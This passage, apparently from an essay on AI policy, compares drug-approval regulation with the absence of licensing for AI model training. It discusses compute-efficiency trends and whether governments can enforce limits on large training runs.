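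The risk therefore depends on which approvals a government relaxes. A shorter contract negotiation or a faster ethics review for a vaccine trial barely helps an attacker, but looser control over dangerous pathogens, or over orders for their DNA, could help attackers as well as vaccine makers. Amodei wants both faster drug approval and stronger safety and security laws, and the two are compatible.

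Developing AI itself requires no comparable permission. An American company can train a more capable model without first showing a regulator that it is safe, although it may need the FDA's agreement to sell it for certain medical uses. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals for a licensing system in which developers would have to run certain tests and the government would decide whether to license the model based partly or wholly on the results. The paper discusses both the reasons for applying this approach to AI and its pitfalls.

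As a result, AI can improve a great deal while a single drug is in trials. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial and approval should take three to four years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine months. If that rate held for three years, developers could match today's performance with a sixteenth of the computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, and other kinds of AI may progress at a different rate.

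The largest AI training runs need enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, and Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce restrictions on such runs for some time. They expect enforcement to get harder as training becomes cheaper, eventually requiring surveillance of far more people and computers.
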